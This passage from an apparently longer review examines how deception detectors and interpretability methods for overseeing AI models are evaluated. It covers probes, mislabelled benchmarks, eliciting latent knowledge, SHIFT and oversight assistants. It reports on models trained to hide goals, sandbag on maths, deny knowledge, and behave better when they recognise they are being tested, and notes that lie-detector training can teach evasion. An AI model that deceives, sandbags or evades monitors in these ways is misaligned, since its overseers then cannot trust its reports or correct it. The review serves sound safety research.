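For each of eight models, they also compared denials of its hidden goal with denials of goals it did not have. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that conceal what they know about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that sandbags on maths. However, a much simpler score did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with the probe's 0.908. It compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying a lie when asked whether it was truthful.

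Another test used politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, and the probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest models. Another language model judged whether the answers were false, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the clearest cases. Treating these answers as deception also requires assuming that the models knew they were false, though the models did sometimes answer truthfully, which is some evidence that they knew. The probes also slightly outperformed text-based monitors at catching agents that secretly pursued a second task.

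### What a label of "deceptive" assumes

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the labelled examples needed to test a detector properly. The paper is mainly about strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal.

Suppose a model writes "All the documents are secure" after reading that someone has broken in. It may be trying to mislead the reader, obeying an instruction to lie, or writing a line for a fictional character. It may also be mistaken because it misread the text. Only the first of these cases is clearly strategic deception, but the sentence is the same in all four.

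A deceptive response can also be a reflex. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To find out, researchers would have to vary the model's evidence about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

Smith and colleagues take one example from MASK, a benchmark of honesty. In the prompt, the model is a secret service agent, there has been a breach, and the President is asking about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which MASK would label as dishonest. But Gemini also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it what job the author of such a prompt probably had, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. It may have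 known that the statement was false within the story without intending to deceive anyone.

That evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may think about whether a scenario is realistic only when asked. The insider trading simulation has the same problem. The model plays a trading bot, Alpha, that can lie to its boss about a tip, and it is unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or just playing a role.

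In another example, the instructions tell Gemini that it is Qwen, a model from a different company. A researcher might label Gemini's claim to be Qwen a lie, because Gemini normally gives its real name. Telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always worked with the MASK prompts, but Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to make it drop the Qwen identity. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen. They conclude that the instructions probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was honest.

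### Why the workarounds fall short

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods. Their approach would not settle the Qwen example, which depends on belief. It is also unclear whether a line of dialogue in a story should count as a false statement.

Researchers can also label a model's answers as honest or deceptive by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. If the model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label "deceptive" is usually correct. But if researchers label everything else as honest, they will mislabel any deception that the model doesn't write about, and more capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning. Researchers also can't tell whether their detector recognises deception or only written plans to deceive.

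After training a belief into a model, as after planting a behaviour, researchers still have to check whether the model really holds it. They have to use much the same methods as for any other model.

Studying agents in realistic settings is more promising, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. If an agent deletes a file and then says it changed nothing, that is better evidence of deception than a chatbot contradicting itself. However, behaviour in these settings has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in them.

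A detector trained on simple lies might still work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept this, but point out that showing that it does would require some trustworthy examples of strategic deception.

### What a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means

Suppose that one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. Out of 100,000 responses:

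| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9 per cent. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, about half would be right.

Real detectors can do much worse than this at the same false-alarm rate, even if their AUROC is high. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for false statements by agents with an AUROC of 0.979. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the probe caught only 18.9 per cent of the deceptive cases. If one case in 1,000 were deceptive, about 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

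These calculations assume that the two error rates are known, but measuring them requires correct labels. Suppose the detector in the table is tested on examples where a fifth of the "deceptive" responses are really harmless role-play and 1 per cent of the "honest" ones are deceptive. The detector would seem to catch only 76 per cent of deceptive responses (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 1) and to have a false-alarm rate of 1.9 per cent (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 95), nearly twice the true rate.

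Bad labels can also make a detector look better than it is. If every example labeled "deceptive" were role-play, a detector of role-play could get a perfect score and still miss every real attempt to deceive.

### Models whose beliefs researchers have checked

Cooney and colleagues tried to provide better labels. They surveyed seven families of openly available models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The developers of one family had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

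Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own, whose reasoning mentions a hidden belief that their answers deny. In some, for example, the belief is about the user's gender, and the answers deny any knowledge of it. To check that this was more than a memorised response, the researchers set tasks that depend on the belief indirectly. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one model used the feminine form of the verb. On such tasks, answers from the versions based on the newer of two Qwen models matched the intended gender 78 per cent of the time.

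They then compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models instructed to lie. The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?". The unrelated-questions method uses only the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as answers to 50 questions about other things. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of lies and the share of honest responses that a detector classifies correctly, so random guessing gives 0.5.

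| Detector | Balanced accuracy: instructed lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: instructed lies | AUROC: trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still ranked trained lies above honest answers fairly often, but with a threshold based on ordinary requests it did little better than guessing. A language model that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favoured it because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where the belief was visible in the reasoning.

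They acknowledge that this is circular. Showing that a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection, so their tests can include only lies that some existing method can detect, and must leave out those for which a new detector is most needed.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results with seven hidden-goal models from this study, so the low scores in the table were partly due to the detectors. They clearly failed only on the model that sandbags on maths. They suggest that the model did not believe it had this goal when they asked, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but researchers who question labels only where a probe disagrees with them will make the probe look more accurate than it is.

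Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a deception probe on one of their own models, which recommends a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. When the model falsely denied having this hidden goal, the probe flagged 94 per cent of its denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of the same denials to users of the free version. They suggest that the model may "believe" it has no hidden goal when it is talking to free users. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, but an auditor who asked as a free user would still have missed the goal.

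### Benchmarks of varied lies

Testing a detector on several kinds of lies can at least show whether it has learned something specific to one kind. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. The lies include false claims about the model's identity, wrong answers to dangerous questions, and denials of knowing an answer the model has given correctly elsewhere.

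Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained a standard probe on other lies and tested it on part of this benchmark. With activations from about two thirds of the way through the model, the AUROC was 0.84 for lies about identity but 0.13 for denials of knowledge. A value that far below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained on the denials reached about 0.95, so the activations did contain something that separates these lies from honest answers.

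A detector may be picking up only the wording of a response. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found that 125 of the 139 lies about knowledge from one Llama model were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a response denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. To control for wording, they compared lies and honest answers that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." A probe-like direction based on questions the model could and couldn't answer separated the lies from the honest answers on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. Across the whole benchmark, none of the six detectors they tested caught half of the lies when allowed 1 per cent false alarms on each dataset's honest answers.

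The labels are still uncertain. When Cooney and colleagues had another model review the wrong answers to dangerous questions, it disagreed with the answer key for 34 per cent of the supposed lies and 13 per cent of the honest responses. The reviewing model may sometimes have been wrong, but some of those "lies" are probably correct answers. In an earlier version of this dataset, Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 often chose a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so on purpose, which does not look like an attempt to deceive. Including more kinds of lie in a benchmark helps expose detectors that don't generalise, but it doesn't make the labels more reliable.

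### When a noisy detector is good enough

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope for lie detectors from a weak one. The strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a probability of at least 95 per cent that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider this far out of reach. The weak hope is that detectors will be useful alongside other tools, even if they partly respond to misbehaviour in general.

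The weak hope is realistic for some purposes. In the example with 100,000 responses, a person who read only the 1,094 flagged responses would find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones after about 1 per cent of the reading. This works if the reader can recognise deception on a closer look, perhaps by checking files or running tests, but not for a denial that reads the same whether it is true or false.

Developers could also use a detector in training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) simulates people who choose between a truthful response and a deceptive one. They choose the lie about 73 per cent of the time if the detector misses it, but only about 12 per cent of the time if the detector flags it. If the detector catches a share s of the lies, they choose the lie with an average probability of

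0.12s + 0.73(1 − s)

This is below one half when s exceeds about 0.38, so even a detector that misses most lies could make the choices favour honesty on average.

The calculation ignores truthful responses that the detector wrongly flags, and assumes that the detector misses lies at random. But training could teach a model to tell the kinds of lie that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, report that training with a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector. In one case they examined closely, the detector responded mostly to whether a statement was true, but it also relied on irrelevant features, which they could exploit with a handwritten response.

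## Proposals to oversee a model by its internal reasoning

A deception detector classifies a single response as deceptive or not. Some researchers hope to learn much more from a model's internals, including what the model has worked out about a situation but does not report, and whether it reached an acceptable answer for a bad reason. People could then decide which outputs to trust even when they cannot judge them directly.

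### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the best-known statement of the problem. Its example is a security system, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The system's predictor takes the camera's current view and a possible plan, which is a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or makes the camera show an old picture, would look as good as one that stops the thief.

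The predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in order to predict that the camera will show a diamond when the real one has gone. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an extra output on the same network, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply the right answers only in easy cases, where the video shows everything that matters, so the reporter has to generalise from those to the hard cases.

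Two very different reporters would do perfectly in training:

- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer whenever the person being simulated would be right, so the training data cannot distinguish them. When tampering would fool that person, only the direct translator reports it. Mistakes in the labels lead training to favour the simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, a perfect translator gets 10 answers marked wrong and a perfect simulator gets none.

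Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels, and look for a case where each one fails. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results, knowing what they did. But a reporter could simulate a very careful person who checks for every trick a human might think of. It would do as well as the translator on these cases and still miss tricks that depend on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, but training a network may produce knowledge more efficiently than any research that people can follow. People could also try to adopt the network's way of modelling the world. In the worst case, that model contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people could not use it to answer the question.

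The last difficulty is an ontology mismatch, meaning that an AI and a human may use different concepts to describe the world. ARC, the research organisation where Christiano and colleagues worked, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues think a correct mapping might seem obviously right once found, but they also want to explain how people would recognise it as correct.

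They reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. A method could fail this demanding standard and still work on most real networks. But nobody could confirm that it had worked in the hard cases without some other way to learn what happened to the diamond.

### Cognition-based oversight

In 2024, Samuel Marks, first author on the auditing-game paper, proposed evaluating models by whether they carry out the intended reasoning, instead of by their inputs and outputs. He calls this cognition-based oversight. Most other approaches try to get more information from the outputs, for example by having two models debate an answer or by breaking the work into steps that a person can check. Marks wanted to know what an overseer could do if the outputs were no help.

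Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, objected that this is not scalable oversight in the usual sense. The term normally means getting better at judging what a model does in a particular case. Whether the model would misbehave in a case nobody is looking at is a separate problem. If the term covered both, Shlegeris argued, solving scalable oversight would solve the whole problem of AI safety.

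Marks mostly agreed and changed his wording, but said he worries most about models that learn to please their evaluators and already produce bad outputs that people fail to notice. Evidence from a model's internals could help people judge those outputs, which is also scalable oversight in Shlegeris's sense. Marks also thought many people wrongly see interpretability as useful only for catching deceptive models, although eliciting latent knowledge is centrally a problem of scalable oversight.

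The distinction affects how researchers can test a tool. They can investigate a flagged output at length, but if the tool predicts misbehaviour in some other situation, they have to find or create that situation.

### Two classifiers that give the same answers

Marks turned his idea into a test problem. Two classifiers are behaviourally identical on an ambiguous set of inputs, meaning that they give the same answer for every input in it, but they sometimes disagree on a wider set. An overseer has examples from the ambiguous set and must work out which classifier is more accurate on the wider set. The overseer may examine activations but has no labelled examples of inputs on which the classifiers disagree. In an easier version, the overseer can see such inputs but does not know which answer is right.

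He and his colleagues solved a simple case with a technique called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They used short biographies of professors and nurses. In the ambiguous set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier meant to recognise the profession could do equally well by recognising gender. The procedure was:

1. Train a classifier on the ambiguous biographies by adding a final layer to Pythia-70M, a small language model.
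2. Train SAEs on several of the language model's components.
3. Use a fast approximation to activation patching to find the features that most affect the classifier's answers on the ambiguous biographies. An arbitrary cut-off left 67 features.
4. Look at the texts that activate each feature and the tokens it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. Of the 67 features, 55 seemed to concern gender.
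5. Set those 55 features to zero.

The researchers then tested the classifier on a balanced set, in which gender did not predict profession.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|
| Original | 62% |
| After removing the 55 features | 89% |
| After also retraining the final layer on the ambiguous set | 93% |

The final figure matches that of a classifier trained directly on the balanced set, so SHIFT did as well as it could have done.

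The original classifier's answers also matched the person's gender 87 per cent of the time. If half of the balanced biographies fitted the old pattern and half broke it, this figure and the classifier's 62 per cent accuracy on profession imply that it was right on about 99 per cent of the first half and followed gender on about 75 per cent of the second. These rates give (0.99 + 0.75)/2, or 87 per cent, for gender and (0.99 + 0.25)/2, or 62 per cent, for profession.

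SHIFT worked because a person could recognise the features and knew that gender should not matter. A feature that activates on "she" and "her" is easy to interpret. The researchers could also measure their success against the labels of the balanced set, which they had held back. An overseer who needed SHIFT in practice would not have those labels.

Unlike the test problem, the experiment had only one classifier to judge. Marks thinks this made the task harder, because the researchers had no good classifier to compare it with.

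A more serious worry is that the SAEs were trained and interpreted using general text, which mentions male nurses and female professors and so may have supplied the evidence that the ambiguous set lacked. Marks replied that people could have interpreted the features about as well from the ambiguous biographies alone. They could not strictly have ruled out that a feature responds to female pronouns only when these refer to a nurse, but he considers this far-fetched. He accepts that such alternatives could be harder to dismiss for larger models and subtler behaviours.

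Sometimes two readings of a neuron are both reasonable. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that causes it to give "the doctor" a masculine article in Spanish. If all the doctors in the data are male and all the males are doctors, the neuron could respond to either property. If it responds to doctors, the model infers gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it responds to males, the model may simply be expressing a gender stated in the text. Distinguishing the two readings requires a text that breaks this pattern.

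### "True" and "true according to smart humans"

Marks expects SHIFT to fail completely on a version of eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose one classifier labels statements by whether they are true, another labels them by whether smart humans think they are true, and the two classifiers agree on easy statements. An overseer could train SAEs and find the features that affect each classifier's answers, but would then have to decide whether a feature stands for "true" or "true according to smart humans".

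A feature that activates on "Paris is in France" and not on "Paris is in Spain" could represent either what is true or what smart humans believe, even if it gets every other checkable statement right. The two kinds of feature would differ only on statements that smart humans get wrong, and an overseer who relies on smart humans does not know which statements those are. Telling the two features apart is therefore as hard as the original problem of telling two classifiers apart.

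Some features would still be warning signs, such as one that represents the questioner's intelligence and affects which answer the classifier gives, not just how it phrases the answer. Marks also suggests studying how features interact in circuits, instead of only what activates them and which outputs they promote. That could help if the two kinds of truth feature receive different inputs. For example, one might depend on features for people's opinions.

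Marks's other suggestion is to look for problems in which bad reasoning is easy to recognise. In the SmartVault, a classifier that predicts what the cameras will show must represent the cameras on every input, while one that tracks the diamond should not need to. Marks thinks interpretability tools should at least be able to show whether an answer depended on the cameras, which seems a fair minimum. But a truthful classifier also gets its evidence through the cameras and might represent them to detect tampering, so an overseer would have to know how the classifier used the representation.

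### Oversight assistants

In *Oversight Foundation Models*, Jacob Steinhardt (2026), a co-founder of Transluce, proposes training "oversight assistants", AI models whose only job is to understand other AI models. He expects them to do this better than people without being more capable in general than the models they study. He is optimistic because many answers about a model are hard to find but easier to check. Finding a prompt that makes a model insult its user may take a long search, but anyone can then try the prompt. Developers can use such checks as a training signal, as Transluce did for its neuron explainer.

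Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* sets out a plan for training an assistant in this way. It would turn each question into a short computer program that runs an experiment on the model under study. To look for sandbagging, the program would:

1. Have a language model write 20 tasks that fit a description, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. Give the model under study each task twice, once with the label "[SAFETY EVAL]" and once without it.
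3. Have another language model rate the technical skill of each reply from 0 to 10.
4. Report whether the average rating was more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

The assistant would learn to work backwards from a result of "yes" and propose a description of tasks that could have produced it. People could then run the program on tasks of that kind and check whether the gap appeared.

Transluce wants to train on about 100,000 programs, many adapted from experiments in published papers, with about 10,000 inputs each, for a total of roughly a billion examples. Running the programs would produce every answer, so Transluce argues that the training data can never be wrong.

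That holds for what a program returns, but the program may be a bad test of the question. A safety label might lead a model to write simpler code with more warnings, which a judge could rate as less skilled even though the model held nothing back. In another of Transluce's programs, a model counts as having a hidden objective if most of its replies advance some goal and it mostly denies pursuing that goal. If a model repairs the servers it runs on because a user asked it to, it helps keep itself running but could truthfully deny that this was its aim.

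Transluce intends to have people rate whether the programs and their explanations capture the questions. It aims for the raters to find them accurate for a majority of questions, which could leave many wrong. The plan has no results yet, and the two example programs also rely on language models as judges.

### No experts to ask

Researchers usually test methods of scalable oversight by sandwiching. They choose a task on which a model knows more than the person judging it but less than some available experts. The test then has three steps:

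1. The model answers questions that the judge cannot reliably answer alone.
2. The judge decides which answers to accept, with help from the oversight method but not from the experts.
3. The experts mark the judge's decisions.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than either the model alone or people without its help. The researchers could measure this because the questions had known answers.

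Nobody can carry out the third step for claims about a model's internals. The closest to an expert is a researcher who has studied the same circuit for months, but the IOI circuit shows how much such a researcher can miss. Developers who plant a behaviour in a model are experts only on what they trained it to do.

A second language model could replace the experts, but someone would then have to measure how often it is right. Comparing it with a third model would not be enough, because models trained on the same published papers could easily share mistakes. Two judges that are wrong in the same 20 per cent of cases would still agree 100 per cent of the time. The judging model may also be unreliable or uncooperative.

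Using such a judge for training also gives the assistant many chances to benefit from the judge's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 90 per cent of correct explanations and 30 per cent of wrong but plausible ones. If the assistant submits ten wrong but plausible explanations, and the judge's mistakes on them are independent, the judge will accept at least one 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Training involves a very large number of attempts and reinforces whatever the judge accepts, so where the truth is hard to find, the assistant learns to convince the judge instead.

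The regress ends only when something other than another opinion, such as an experiment, a held-out label, or a proof, determines the answer.

### Judging explanations by their practical use

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a change of direction in a post titled *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but was disappointed by the progress. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, which give measurable results on today's models and stand in for problems that researchers expect with future ones. It also starts with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or training a probe, and tries more complicated ones only if these fail.

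The team's work on SAEs in 2024 was one reason for the change. The team had measured progress by how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations from a few features. The scores improved, but the researchers could not say what a given error meant for anything they wanted to do. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the probes mostly did not. They still consider SAEs useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

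Their main example of pragmatic work comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on a set of existing alignment tests, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better than this method.

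The intervention was useful because it showed that a perfect score could not be taken at face value. The 8 per cent is harder to interpret. Subtracting the direction may have removed the model's suspicion, but it may also have made the model behave worse by disturbing it in some other way. Nanda's team calls this a core difficulty. Researchers could settle the question by observing how the model behaves when it is sure that nobody is testing it, but the tests were supposed to reveal that behaviour.

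Marks also recommends practical tests, arguing in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* that if researchers use an insight to solve a problem that nobody else can solve, even a toy one, this is evidence that the insight is real. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* adds that standard machine learning is better for problems that people can readily detect from behaviour. Good test problems are scarce because researchers need to know the answer to grade the results, but investigators must be unable to get it from the model's behaviour. SHIFT met both conditions, but in many audits of planted behaviours, black-box tools did at least as well as white-box ones.

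A proxy task can also reward the wrong thing, such as a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions. Nanda's team sensibly advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on their proxy but fail at the real goal, though this again depends on the researchers' judgement.

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes a ground truth for interpretability: a good explanation enables experts to catch errors, and a correct localization leads to a change that fixes them. He imagines a doctor who questions a model's diagnosis, sees which associations led to it, and asks for a correction, which an agent then makes by permanently changing the model.

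One of Barez's examples shows why the experts' verdicts need checking too. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The model diagnoses a lung infection, and the explanation shows that it ignored the flight. Barez treats jet lag as the more likely diagnosis and suggests steering the model towards it. But shortness of breath after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs, which neither diagnosis covers. Permanently steering the model towards jet lag could make it more dangerous, even if the explanation of its reasoning was completely accurate. Researchers could reduce this problem by using cases in which later tests had confirmed the diagnosis.

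Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue more broadly for evaluating interpretability by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. This test would expose explanations that help nobody, but would miss a false explanation that happens to suggest a useful intervention. That matters if overseers later rely on the same explanation for a different decision.

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to Nanda's team, Steinhardt agrees that research needs measurable tasks but wants to train an assistant on them directly. These should be tasks that the assistant can do well only by learning about the network's internal structure, such as predicting the results of interventions. People also need access to what the assistant has learned. Transluce attempts this with Predictive Concept Decoders, in which an encoder reduces a model's activations to a short list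 of concepts and a decoder has to answer questions about the model from that list alone.

The list is a safeguard because the decoder cannot use anything in the activations that the encoder left out. But people still have to work out what each concept means, and a label can be too broad, as it was for the "don't stop" neuron. The decoder may also fill gaps with general knowledge about how language models behave, as an activation verbalizer can. Researchers could check by changing a concept and seeing whether the decoder's answer and the original model's behaviour both change as the label implies.

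Steinhardt also suggests rewarding assistants for how well people do after reading their answers. This would measure what overseers care about, provided that the people are tested on questions with known answers. He says another language model could replace the people, which would make training much cheaper, but someone would have to show that what helps this model also helps people.

### Proofs and heuristic arguments

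A computer can check a proof mechanically, without any judgment. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses such proofs to evaluate explanations of small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them would prove its exact accuracy but would not explain how it works.

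To cover many inputs at once, a shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works, for example that a head attends most to the largest number and copies it. The proof also has to assume the worst about everything this explanation of the model leaves out, so it may guarantee an accuracy well below the real one. A good explanation lets a short proof guarantee nearly the full accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to better guarantees. Their main difficulty was that small errors with no apparent structure added up and weakened the guarantee.

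Researchers at ARC have proposed heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving a bound on it. A heuristic argument treats parts of a network as independent until someone points out a connection. Suppose a model misbehaves only when two internal signals are both active, and each is active on 1 per cent of inputs. The first estimate is that both are active on 0.01 × 0.01 of inputs, or one in 10,000. If someone shows that the same word always triggers both signals, the estimate rises to one in 100. Such estimates could be useful for failures too rare to observe in testing.

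The same approach could score an explanation by adding its length to the surprise that remains once we have it. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 1,000 coin tosses that all come up heads, which is 1,000 bits of surprise. An explanation that takes 300 bits to write down and leaves 100 bits of surprise has a total of 400, which is better than having no explanation. A list of all the answers would leave no surprise but would take 1,000 bits to write down, so its total would be the same as with no explanation.

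Both standards would reduce the need for a judge, but someone still has to state the behaviour precisely. This is easy when the behaviour is finding the largest number. There is no comparable definition of "the model is not misleading the user", and no proof can show that a proposed definition captures what people mean. A heuristic argument can also be badly wrong if researchers miss an important connection, so they would have to test its estimates against failures they can count.

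### Grades of evidence

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose TRUST, a five-tier framework for grading interpretation methods, instead of looking for one decisive test. They complain that researchers often validate these methods on only a few very specific examples.

| Tier | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | The model predicts well, and the explanation matches its internal logic and helps a particular user with a particular task |
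| 2. Expert review | Independent experts can check the explanations efficiently, ideally without knowing which ones are controls |
| 3. Shared meaning | Similar inputs lead to similar explanations, and different readers understand them in the same way |
| 4. Transfer | The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers |
| 5. New predictions | The explanations lead to new experiments or interventions, whose results confirm them |

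Their main example is the iterative random forest, which combines many decision trees and looks for variables that repeatedly occur together on the same path through a tree. In a study of a heart disease, biologists reviewed gene interactions proposed by the method, mixed with random ones and others from the middle of its ranking, without knowing which were which. Interpretability researchers could easily copy this design by mixing an agent's explanations with deliberately false ones and counting how many of the false ones a judge accepts.

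The fifth tier is harder to apply to oversight. In biology, a laboratory experiment can show whether two genes interact, but this confirms a claim about the genes, and an overseer needs to confirm a claim about the model. A method could help biologists discover real gene interactions and still be wrong about how a language model arrived at them. With decision trees, a researcher can read the paths and see which variables the model combines. Nobody can do this for a large language model, so the requirement that Sanchez and Yu place in the first tier, as a baseline, is the hardest one for an overseer to meet.

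### Automated research with held-out tests

AI systems could also invent interpretability methods. One agent would develop a method using a set of training tasks. A second agent would then attempt tasks that the first never saw during development, with and without the method. The first would earn a reward if the method made the second more accurate or reduced the computation it needed. Suitable tasks take a lot of computation to solve from behaviour alone but little to check. They include predicting which new training example would improve a model most, or how widely a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safety training) will work.

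The developers would have to leave out tasks that need a language model as judge, because a long search for better methods would find ones that exploit the judge's biases. This would exclude many of the questions that overseers most want to ask, so the developers would have to hope that methods developed on other tasks also work on these. That is plausible in some cases. For example, a method that reveals how well a model could do on a task might also reveal when the model is doing badly on purpose. It is much less plausible that the methods would reveal a goal that a model pursues over far longer stretches of work than any in the training tasks.

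Even for tasks similar to those in the tests, the evidence may be weak. Suppose developers have 25 suitable tasks and keep eight for the final test. If a method succeeds on all eight, the calculation used earlier for six circuits gives 95 per cent confidence only that it succeeds on at least 69 per cent of such tasks. If developers test many methods on the same eight tasks and keep the best, they need a new set of tasks to measure how well it works.
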